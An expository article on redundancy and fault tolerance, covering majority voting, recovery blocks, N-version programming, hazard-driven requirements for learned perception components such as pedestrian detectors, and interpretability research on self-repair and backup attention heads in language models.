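# Redundancy and fault tolerance for components whose functions are learned from data

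## Redundancy, and what changes when a function is learned

Redundancy means giving a system more parts than its task strictly needs, so that the system keeps working when some of them fail. It is the main tool of fault tolerance, the branch of engineering that assumes parts will fail and tries to keep those failures from affecting the user. Airliners, railway signals and space probes all depend on it. Much of the theory goes back to the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952), whose "majority organ" was the forerunner of the voting circuits described below.

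Engineers developed these methods for parts with written specifications of what they should do. A learned component has no such specification, and its behaviour comes from training on data. Several assumptions of the older methods therefore no longer hold, and identifying them requires some detail about how those methods work.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. A failure is a departure from correct service, visible from outside the system. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what people judge to be the cause.

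If one memory cell in a brake controller sticks at the value 1, the controller has a fault, which stays dormant until the program uses the cell. When the program stores a wheel speed there and the stuck cell changes the number, the controller contains an error. The error has no effect if the program overwrites the number before using it. Otherwise the controller may command the wrong brake pressure, which is a failure. The controller's failure is in turn a fault in the car as a whole, and the same sequence begins again at that level. Fault tolerance detects or masks errors before they become failures.

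Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against a system's function, meaning what people intend it to do, rather than against its specification. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, because the specification left something out. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and they may disagree about whether it was a failure. These cases are exceptions for a brake controller but come up much more often with learned components.

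How much redundancy helps against a fault depends largely on the fault's origin. Random hardware faults come from wear, radiation or power surges, and they usually affect only one unit. A design fault is a mistake made during development, such as a wrong formula or a forgotten case, and every copy of the design contains it. Hardware has design faults too. Microprocessor makers publish lists of them, called "errata", and often discover them only after production has started.

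Identical copies protect reasonably well against physical faults, assuming hardware units fail independently, but poorly against a design fault that the same input triggers every time, since all the copies then give the same wrong answer at once. Some design faults, however, depend on a rare combination of internal state and timing, and for those it can be enough to return to an earlier state and run the same program again. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parallel parts fail on the same occasion for a shared reason. Such a failure is dangerous partly because it is hard to notice. The parts tend to produce similar errors, so comparing their outputs shows no discrepancy.

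### Three channels and a vote

The classic arrangement for hardware is triple modular redundancy. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed it for computers in space and military service, where repair during operation was impractical. The designer replaces one module with three identical ones, called channels, which process the same input at the same time. A circuit called a voter passes on whatever value at least two channels share, so if one channel breaks, the other two outvote it. There is always a majority because the outputs are binary and the number of channels is odd.

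The benefit is easy to calculate if the channels fail independently and the voter never fails. Let *p* be each channel's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on one input drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The majority is wrong in two cases. All three channels may fail, with probability *p*³. Or exactly two may fail while the third works; the working channel can be any of the three, so this has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The sum is

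3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

With *p* = 0.01, this gives 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298. If each channel fails once in a hundred demands, the system fails about once in 3,400.

The gain shrinks quickly as the channels get worse. At *p* = 0.1 the majority fails with probability 0.028, an improvement of less than a factor of four. Voting helps only while 3*p*² − 2*p*³ is smaller than *p*, which for *p* between 0 and 1 means *p* < 0.5. At 0.5 voting makes no difference, and above 0.5 it makes failure more likely. For example, three channels that each fail with probability 0.6 produce a wrong majority with probability 0.648. Lyons and Vanderkulk state the same rule in terms of reliability, *R* = 1 − *p*, and conclude that redundancy can greatly improve a system that is already reliable but does little for an unreliable one, or makes it worse.

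They got round the limit by voting on smaller pieces. They considered a computer that must run for as long as its average time to failure, which under their model gives it a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Triplicating the whole machine would lower that chance to about 31 per cent, but dividing it into 60 modules and triplicating each one would raise it to 95 per cent. Real voters can also fail, so past some point the extra voting circuits reduce reliability more than the smaller modules improve it. With voting circuits of reliability 0.999, the best result in this example is 98.8 per cent, at about 1,000 modules. The voters are also triplicated so that no single voter can bring down the machine.

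All these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Suppose that each channel still fails once in a hundred demands, but that one failure in ten has a cause that makes all three channels fail together. Such failures alone defeat the vote once in a thousand demands and raise its total failure probability to about 0.0012, four times the figure for independent channels. Neither a more reliable voter nor a fourth or fifth channel with the same weakness would prevent these shared failures.

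### Protection against design faults

Software does not wear out, so its faults are design faults, and running three copies of a program does not protect against a mistake in it. In the 1970s researchers proposed two remedies that rely on diversity, which means deliberately making the parts different to keep them from failing together.

Brian Randell, at Newcastle, introduced the recovery block in a 1975 paper, *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (reprinted as Randell, 1978). The paper gives the method's target as "residual design inadequacies", mistakes left in the program after testing, as opposed to occasional hardware malfunctions. The programmer writes a primary routine, one or more alternatives that do the same job differently, and an acceptance test for the result. On entering the block, the system saves the values that the routine might change, then runs the primary routine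 and applies the test. If the result passes, the program moves on. If not, the system restores the saved values and runs the next alternative. It reports an error only when every alternative has failed the test. Randell (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, classes the method as backward error recovery because it returns to an earlier state instead of trying to repair the current one.

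Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming in 1977. Several teams write programs from the same specification without contact with each other, often in different languages and with different algorithms. The programs run in parallel and a voter compares their results. In their survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, Baudry and Monperrus (2014) distinguish random diversity, where the teams only work apart, from enforced diversity, where a project requires them to use different algorithms or data structures. Both forms rely on the expectation that separate teams will seldom make the same mistake, which experiments from 1986 onwards put in doubt.

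According to Avižienis, N-version software detects errors with a generic decision rule that checks for consensus among the versions, whereas a recovery block needs an acceptance test specific to each service. The test takes more thought because someone has to know what a good result looks like. This is simple for a program that sorts a list, because the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. A consensus rule doesn't need that knowledge, but it needs a way to determine when two results are the same. Both methods start with people who know what the program is for and have written it down.

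### A pedestrian detector

A car's camera-based pedestrian detector, for example, receives an image and returns a list of boxes, one around each person it has found, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If a box lies in the car's path, the planning software brakes. The detector learned its function from examples rather than from a programmed description of a person. Its developers collected images, had people draw a box around every pedestrian, and adjusted the parameters of a neural network until its boxes came close to the drawn ones.

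The vocabulary of faults, errors and failures still applies, up to a point. If the detector returns no box for a man in a wheelchair at dusk, the detector has failed. The car's picture of the road then contains an error, and if the car does not brake, the car has failed. The fault is harder to locate. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several candidates. The training images may have gaps, perhaps too few wheelchairs. Training tends to favour common cases at the expense of rare ones. The network may have learned to rely on an accidental clue, as did a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. Annotators may have misplaced or omitted boxes. Separately, a distant figure in rain or poor light may be ambiguous to any camera. A developer who suspects one of these causes can collect more images and retrain, but there is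 no faulty line of code to correct.

Suppose the designer protects the car with three redundant detectors and a voter. The older methods relied on three assumptions that no longer hold when the detectors are trained.

A learned component has no written functional specification, meaning a statement of required behaviour against which anyone can judge any output right or wrong. "Report every pedestrian within 50 metres" leaves "pedestrian" undefined. It does not settle whether to report a figure on a poster, or a child behind a parked van with only her shoes in view, and a programmer cannot turn it into a rule about pixels. The National Academies likewise find it unclear how anyone would specify that an image contains a car. The component has a set of training examples instead, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on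 an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs.

The loss affects recovery blocks. A developer can write a partial acceptance test that rejects boxes extending outside the image and people four metres tall, but an empty list of boxes passes it. To catch a missed pedestrian, the test would have to find the pedestrian, which is the task the developer could not write down.

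Conventional specifications also have gaps, which the definition of failure in Avižienis and colleagues allows for, so the difference is partly one of degree. But when engineers find a gap in a written specification, they can amend the text and check every version of the program against it. With the detector, they can add examples and retrain it, but then they have to retest it to find out what else has changed.

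Learned components also lose exact agreement between correct outputs. The voter of Lyons and Vanderkulk compared ones and zeros. Three detectors that all find the same woman may place the left edge of her box at pixels 409, 412 and 415, with scores of 0.77, 0.91 and 0.84. All three are right but no two are equal, so a voter that requires identical outputs finds no majority. The designer has to decide how far two boxes may differ and still count as one person. A narrow tolerance turns harmless differences into alarms, while a wide one can merge two children walking side by side. Conventional programs that compute with decimals have a milder form of this problem, but their common specification can define how the voter compares results. No document supplies such a rule for the detectors, and designers have tried several ways of combining learned outputs without one.

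Redundancy also depends on mistakes having separate origins. Three copies of one trained network, given the same image, return the same boxes, so they protect the car against a broken processor but not against a missed pedestrian. Training three networks from different random starting points produces three different detectors, but they still learn from the same images and the same annotators' habits. If they share a camera, low sun will blind them all at once. Where wheelchairs are rare in the data, all three are likely to be weak on wheelchairs. An average failure rate can hide this. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred overall may miss most wheelchair users at dusk, and for them *p* would be above 0.5, where voting does harm even if the three detectors fail independently. The designer can separate the origins further by using other data, another network architecture or another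 kind of sensor, but can only find out how much independence this adds by measuring it.

Engineers and researchers have responded to these losses in five ways. Some hold that before adding any redundancy, designers must do a functional analysis to work out what each part has to do, how it can go wrong and what harm would follow. Others expect to work out the function after training, by studying what the finished component does and how it does it. A third group favors diversity, training several different components and relying on each to compensate for the others' mistakes. A fourth relies on a guard, a simpler part that monitors the learned component and can override it or switch to a safe backup. A fifth tries to verify the learned component itself, by proof or by testing, so that the case for safety can rest on it directly.

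## The view that the function must be analysed before redundancy is added

Dependability engineers, who build and certify flight controls and reactor shutdown equipment, establish what a system must do and what harm it could cause before they decide which parts to duplicate or guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the fullest case for keeping that order when some parts are learned.

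They describe a system as being in one of four states: working correctly, containing an error, failed safely (a train halts after a fault) or failed unsafely (the train crashes). The system can return from the error state to the working state only if some part of it recognises the error, which requires comparison with a well-defined requirement.

Suppose two of the car's three pedestrian detectors return an empty list and the third returns a box around a figure on a bus-stop poster. The voter correctly drops the box. If the figure were a child standing in front of the poster, the same vote would discard the only correct answer. In both cases, the voter has only the information that one channel differs from the other two. Comparing outputs cannot establish whether that difference is an error, because the answer depends on what the system ought to report.

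Even the choice of voting rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a car has three detectors, and each independently misses 1 per cent of pedestrians and reports a non-existent one in 1 per cent of cases where the road is clear. If the car brakes when any detector reports a person, it misses one pedestrian in a million but brakes for nothing in about 3 per cent of clear-road cases. If all three must agree, it misses about 3 per cent of pedestrians but brakes for nothing in only one clear-road case in a million. A majority vote puts both rates at about 0.03 per cent. An engineer who has not worked out the harm from each mistake has no basis for choosing between these designs.

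This view is compatible with fault tolerance for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby think that nobody can currently show that such a component contains few faults, so designers cannot rely mainly on keeping faults out. They must therefore rely on fault tolerance more than they would in an airliner, which makes the requirements behind it more important.

### From hazards to an implementation

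The analysis begins with hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of harm. For a car with emergency braking, one hazard is keeping its speed when a person is in its path. Another is braking hard for no reason when a lorry is close behind.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is one of several methods engineers use to find hazards. Analysts apply a list of guidewords to each output of the system, asking what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For the brake command, "absent" leads to the first hazard above and "wrong" to the second. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may call for extra guidewords such as "is a lie" or "is biased".

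Nancy Leveson's System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) addresses accidents in which every part worked as required but the parts interacted in a way nobody foresaw. Analysts using it examine the machine's operators and the organisation around it as well as the machine itself. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring prescription drugs and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

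Engineers have little experience with systems that do something new, so they also use prototypes and simulations. The car industry does this under the heading "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which covers harm from a function that is inadequate for the situation even though no part is broken. Critics of this approach note that even massive experiments are incomplete. They would add formal methods, which can in principle examine every case within a given context.

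Engineers derive requirements from the hazards. These requirements describe the effects the system should have on the world. For example, "The car shall stop before it reaches a person standing in its lane" is a requirement because it mentions neither cameras nor networks. It rests on assumptions about the surroundings, such as the tyres' grip on a wet road. Bloomfield and Rushby say that stating these assumptions is often the most difficult and error-prone part of the whole undertaking. In the next step, called requirements validation, engineers must argue that the requirements eliminate or mitigate the hazards under these assumptions. This usually takes several rounds because a remedy can bring new hazards. For example, a fire-suppression system can fail, and an emergency brake can cause a rear-end collision.

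The specification comes next and defines how the system will meet its requirements. Alongside it, the architecture divides the system into components, limits the spread of faults between them and keeps the critical ones small. Redundancy belongs at this stage, after engineers have settled which failures it should mask. Finally, they build the system and check for what Bloomfield and Rushby call intent, correctness and innocuity.

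Intent means that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. Correctness means that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. Both hold only under the stated architecture and assumptions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not derived from the requirements can do no unacceptable harm. For example, if a program needs two trigonometric functions and its developers install a whole mathematical library, they have to show this for the rest of the library.

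Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, cite civil aviation's record in support. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft that came from a failure to verify the system against its safety requirements, although the industry relies mainly on code review, static analysis and testing. They trace the failures that did occur to requirements validation and the steps that feed into it. Their example is the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where the MCAS flight-control software pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The developers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in that single sensor.

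Three perfect copies of that software, fed by the same sensor, would all have voted to push the nose down. The record therefore supports doing the analysis first. But the record comes from conventional software, whose verification is well understood, though slow and expensive. It gives no reason to expect verification to remain the dependable step once the software is learned, and Bloomfield and Rushby expect that it will not.

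### Where the chain breaks for the detector

The first steps work for the pedestrian detector. An analyst can see that hitting someone is a hazard, and require that the car stop in time, without knowing how a neural network works. The difficulty starts with specifying the detector itself. The specification would have to define the detector's output for every image, so that any detector that met it would always give the car what it needed.

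Dictionary definitions are of limited help. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) discusses Merriam-Webster's definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which, read literally, excludes a man in a wheelchair. The word "person" is closer to the intended meaning but is no easier to turn into a rule about pixels.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a more formal definition of a pedestrian as something with a head, a torso, arms and legs. The paper says this definition has a grounding problem, because "leg" and "torso" are as hard to specify in pixels as "pedestrian". It proposes accepting specifications in forms better suited to images, provided they have a precise meaning and allow automated reasoning. One candidate is the deformable part model, which represents an object as visual parts in a flexible arrangement. This eases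 the problem but does not remove it, because developers usually fit such models to example images too.

In practice the training examples stand in for the specification, which weakens each of the three checks. To check intent, engineers would have to show that a detector that behaves as the examples indicate always lets the car stop in time. The white paper therefore holds a dataset to the standards of a written specification, including correctness, consistency and completeness. It treats representativeness as necessary for completeness, but no set of examples is ever complete.

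Correctness is nearly as hard to establish. If a network reproduces its training examples, the training worked, but *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that this is different from verifying the result. Innocuity may be the hardest of the three. A network that uses snow to recognise bears has learned something nobody asked for, but this is spread over the same parameters as everything useful, so a reviewer cannot point to it as they could to an unused library function. Some researchers hope to find such things by examining the network's internals.

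### What engineers can still analyse

The function of the whole car can still be analysed, because its hazards arise in the street. This analysis can reveal problems that no test of the detector would. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. Detecting every pedestrian correctly would not have prevented these incidents.

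Engineers can also specify part of a component's behaviour. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, assumes that each component has a complete specification. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* argues that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable" and proposes relaxing that requirement. Developers would write partial specifications where possible, and would also have to specify the training set and measure how well it covers the conditions of use. According to the paper, more or better training data alone probably cannot bring the error rate low enough where the potential harm is severe. As one additional safeguard, it considers letting the learned component choose only among behaviours already known to be safe.

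*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, illustrates partial requirements. The recognition component must identify pedestrians within 50 metres and inside the camera's field of view, whatever their size or appearance, in every situation within the system's permitted conditions. The requirement on posture covers upright poses only, so the system is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road. Here too, "pedestrian" is undefined, and it is unclear whether the requirements cover the man in the wheelchair. But a reviewer can see that ambiguity in the written requirements and object to it before anyone has trained a network, whereas with only a folder of images the reviewer would have to notice who was missing.

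"Permitted conditions" means the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system may operate. Narrowing it reduces what engineers have to analyse. A car that drives itself only on motorways in daylight and good weather will seldom meet a child behind a parked van. The National Academies describe an approach in which developers divide the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and set requirements for each. Developers can then demand a lower error rate where a mistake would do more harm, and a system that performs poorly on wheelchair users at dusk can fail that requirement even if its average performance is good. To check the requirements, the National Academies suggest applying diversity to them, by having several teams write them independently and seeing how far they agree.

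A restricted domain protects people only if the system stays inside it. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may need computer vision, and a learned fog detector also makes mistakes. To train such a detector, developers have to collect examples of all the ways the car might leave its domain. Unfamiliar vehicles and objects also appear inside the domain, on motorways in good weather.

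### From a safety target to a miss rate

The people training a network can make little use of a system-level requirement until someone converts it into a figure they can measure. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety cases for learned perception tend to deal with the component alone, while the safety requirements for automated driving apply to the whole system. They offer a template for an argument connecting the two. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a numerical example from aviation.

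The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network classifies successive camera images by whether they contain the sign. A conventional program combines 12 of these results and confirms a sign if enough are positive. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and needs roughly 20 more to stop. If the network can first recognise the sign from 85 metres, that leaves just over a second for detection.

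The derivation starts with how much harm a failure of the warning could cause. Pilots look out for these signs themselves, and the warning is there in case they are distracted, so its malfunction counts as a minor failure condition. Aviation rules allow such a condition up to once in a thousand flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine into system failures, then divides this allowance among the parts. Adjusted for an average of two such signs per flight, the limit for the learned component is one failure to confirm a sign per 5,000 taxi operations (2 × 10⁻⁴ per operation).

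The 12 images act like 12 channels, and the counting program is their voter. Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the program requires at least six positive reports, it fails when seven or more images are misses. Assuming that the misses are independent, the probability of this is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*ⁱ(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the 12 images are misses. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. So the developers of the network receive a concrete instruction: in testing, it must find the sign in at least 90 per cent of the images that contain one. To keep the difference between the measured and the true error rate within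 0.012, with at most one chance in a thousand of exceeding it, Pai calculates a need for at least 26,393 independent test images.

The threshold affects how many images the network may miss. If the program requires five positive reports, the limit is about 18 per cent, and if it requires seven, the limit falls to about 9 per cent. A lower threshold also makes false warnings easier to trigger. Pai leaves these to later work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until false warnings are included.

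A network that fails in one image out of ten can thus meet a requirement of one failure in 5,000. Almost all of that gain depends on the misses being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Successive images show nearly the same scene to the same network. In the extreme case, where the network either finds a sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the permitted rate. Much weaker dependence can also break the requirement. If one sign in a thousand is so faded that the network misses it in every image, those signs alone cause failures at five times the permitted rate, while barely changing the average miss rate.

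In response, Pai uses the formula to set the requirement but not to show that a network meets it. Testers have to check every requirement, including the original limit of one unconfirmed sign in 5,000, on realistic sequences with dependent images. With that condition the derivation is reasonable, though the safety argument then depends on the limit on unconfirmed signs, and the 90 per cent figure is mainly a development target. The analysis also makes the need for independence explicit before anyone builds the system, whereas a team that began by counting votes over 12 images might have taken the improvement for granted.

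### Models without a fixed purpose

Pai could calculate a tolerable miss rate because the component had one job in one place. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that when a system has a specific purpose, engineers can identify the harms it might do, estimate their size and derive how dependable it has to be. They contrast this with a large language model, which can be adapted to many tasks through instructions in ordinary language and so has no specific purpose. Its developers do not know whether a customer will use it to draft letters or to summarise medical records, so they cannot list the hazards in advance.

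Whoever builds an application on the model is therefore responsible for the steps of the traditional process up to and including requirements validation. Similarly, the US aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Giving a general model a narrow job makes much of the analysis feasible again and can remove some hazards entirely. For example, a medical-advice service does not need to ask its underlying model about chemical weapons, and its designers can prevent it from doing so.

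The hazards of a new application are often easier to foresee than they seem. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend imagining how a careless or malicious person would behave in the application's position. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations on Twitter, and within a day hostile users had taught it to post racist messages. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have anticipated this.

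General rules built into the model are a weaker substitute, because applying them correctly depends on the circumstances. A language model asked to rewrite a passage may be helping someone improve their English or helping a plagiarist, and the text alone may not show which. Some of the worst outcomes also involve no malfunction. If three models all give accurate instructions for making a biological weapon, a voter comparing their answers will detect no disagreement. Designers can identify that agreement as a hazard only by analysing the application.

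### When nobody can specify the task

The obvious objection to this view is that developers often choose machine learning because nobody can write the specification. If engineers could state in full what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, they could program the detector and assure it in the usual way. A rule that requirements must come first would therefore exclude machine learning from the tasks where it is most useful.

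Dependability engineers can reply that a hazard is often easier to specify than the task that creates it. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, however complicated the learned controller is. In a car, the main system must distinguish a pedestrian from a cyclist to predict where each will go, but a simpler safety function could treat both as obstacles and keep a wide margin around them. Designers can sometimes simplify the task as well, for example by running an autonomous shuttle on its own enclosed track so that it no longer has to find pedestrians among traffic.

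Developers can also use system-level safety requirements during training. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes training a perception model with feedback that depends partly on whether the whole system meets a formal safety specification. Developers must formalise what the vehicle has to avoid, but they don't need to formalise human perception. Such training may reduce the mistakes that matter most, but it does not establish how the model will behave in situations that the training left out.

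The reply is most convincing where harm depends on position, speed or force, and less so for a system that writes text. "Offensive" is no easier to define than "pedestrian", and rules against offensive material can conflict with free speech, so people have to agree on a policy before engineers can write a requirement. In the 2025 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that for many uses of language models it is hard to specify or check for correct output.

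Even for the car, stating the hazard solves only part of the problem. It helps with the three boxes whose left edges lay at pixels 409, 412 and 415, because the designer can work out whether a six-pixel difference could change when the car brakes and set the voter's tolerance accordingly. But if one detector reports a person in the lane and the other two report an empty road, the requirement to stop for people is not enough to determine which is right. Something still has to perceive the road correctly, and for most roads that means another learned component.

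## The view that the function can be worked out after training

Even if nobody can specify what a network should learn, engineers can inspect every parameter once it is trained. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, try to work out from those parameters what the network does. On this view, engineers can do the functional analysis after training. They would establish what each part of the network does and how it can fail, then decide what to duplicate or monitor.

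The most detailed work of this kind concerns language models rather than pedestrian detectors. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. Together these heads find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains, which is a procedure a programmer could have written. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

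If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, as this account holds, a text that repeats both names should mislead it. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, but they used their knowledge of it to guide their search.

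### How ablation works

The main tool is ablation, which means disabling a part and measuring the effect. Researchers first choose a behaviour and a number that measures it. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues used the difference between the scores of the two names, which averaged 3.56 in the intact model. The researchers then replace the output of one head with another value, run the model on the same sentences and let all the later parts recompute their outputs. The resulting drop in the score difference is an estimate of the head's contribution.

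The effect of replacing a head's output depends heavily on the replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but if later parts rely on the head's usual level of output, a zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the information the head carries. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and instead used the head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average preserves the information that a name is expected but removes the information about which name. A third method, resampling, uses the head's output on a different text.

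Replacing a head's output with an average or a resampled value is better for finding out what the head does, while replacing it with zero is closer to what happens when the circuit that computes the head stops working.

### Redundancy that nobody designed

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, though they had expected it to collapse. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name to the output. The team called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight had behaved much like the originals.

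Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. Removing the three name movers changed the score difference, originally 2.57, by 0.28, or about 11 per cent. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Engineers would expect this pattern from redundant parts, where losing one does little damage unless the others are lost too.

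The effect also occurs in larger models and for larger parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole layers of a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named player is known for. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the predicted word, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that score when the layer is ablated and all later layers recompute. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer can spread to later ones. After the loss of one attention layer, a later one increased its contribution. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the predicted word also lowered it less. At the middle layers, these two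 responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on the kind of text used to train them, including a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the model Pythia-1B. They define

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the score of the correct next word and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablation removes all of that, but the score falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

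They found self-repair in models of many sizes, but it was partial on average and varied widely from word to word. For some words the later parts restored almost nothing, and for others they overcompensated, so the prediction improved after the ablation. The 5 per cent loss in GPT-2 small therefore comes from a favourable case. The coverage that self-repair provides has to be measured for each head and each text, whereas a designer who duplicates a part knows which failures the duplicate covers.

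Nobody has established why networks develop these backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts so that the network learns to manage without them. McGrath and colleagues rejected this explanation because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks parts of the network and so favours networks that can tolerate damage. Rushing and Nanda lean towards another hypothesis, in which each layer refines a running guess and several heads can do the same job. Once one head has done it, the others are not needed. They report that the "backup" heads also move names in ordinary text without any ablation. If so, these heads have regular work and are not just held in reserve. Some basic jobs seem to have no backup. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that the model does not compensate for the loss of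 induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

### Why removing an important part may change little

Unplugging any one of the three channels in a triplicated computer leaves the output unchanged, so a person without the wiring diagram who unplugged each in turn might decide that all three are useless. Researchers who ablate a trained network one part at a time are in the same position. Gong and colleagues prove that every measurement of single parts in the intact network can give the same result for a completely dormant backup as for a part that does nothing. The two differ only once the primary part is gone.

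Removing a part can also understate its contribution when the part has no backup. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one part raises the score of a word and a later part cancels 70 per cent of the increase. If the first part adds 1.0, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the first part also ends the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though the part was contributing 1.0.

The remedy is to remove parts in combination, but the 26 heads of the name circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compared the two. With random subsets and with whole classes of heads, the results stayed close, which suggested that the circuit was complete. They then searched for discrepancies and found subsets for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original score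 difference, showing that even a carefully studied circuit had left out much of what the model could fall back on.

Gong and colleagues reduce the number of tests by measuring the effect of ablating each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. Their ranking places a randomly chosen known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that measures only the intact model. The top of the list still includes heads that are not backups, and the analyst has to know the primary heads before starting. For a pedestrian detector, that would mean already knowing which parts normally recognise a wheelchair.

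### Backups and counterweights

Rushing and Nanda found that some of the compensation comes from a normalisation step, not from spare parts taking over. Before the model computes its final scores, this step rescales the running total of all the parts' outputs. Removing a head often shrinks the total, so the step amplifies what is left. They estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, but warn that the figure is only a rough guide. They also note that ablation can put the network into internal states that no real input would produce, so some apparent repair may be a side effect of the method. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

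Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, they turned their signal down by degrees. The strength of the signal, λ, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they carry the signal for the opposite answer. A standby part would do nothing until λ fell below some level and would then start to contribute. A "counterweight", which always opposes the main neurons in proportion to their signal, would follow a straight line:

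*E*(λ) = *a* + γλ

*E* is the part's contribution to the correct answer, *a* is the share that does not depend on the main neurons, and γ is the strength and direction of the part's response to them. Counterweights have a negative γ. For example, with *a* = 0.2 and γ = −0.5, the part lowers the score by 0.3 in the intact model and raises it by 0.2 when λ is 0. An ordinary ablation would show only the 0.5 increase, which looks the same as a backup switching on.

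Of 81 later parts that the main neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths with a median error of 9 per cent of each part's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the parts tested. But those parts were selected for outputs that favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and the tests used one kind of task, so other functions may have a different mixture.

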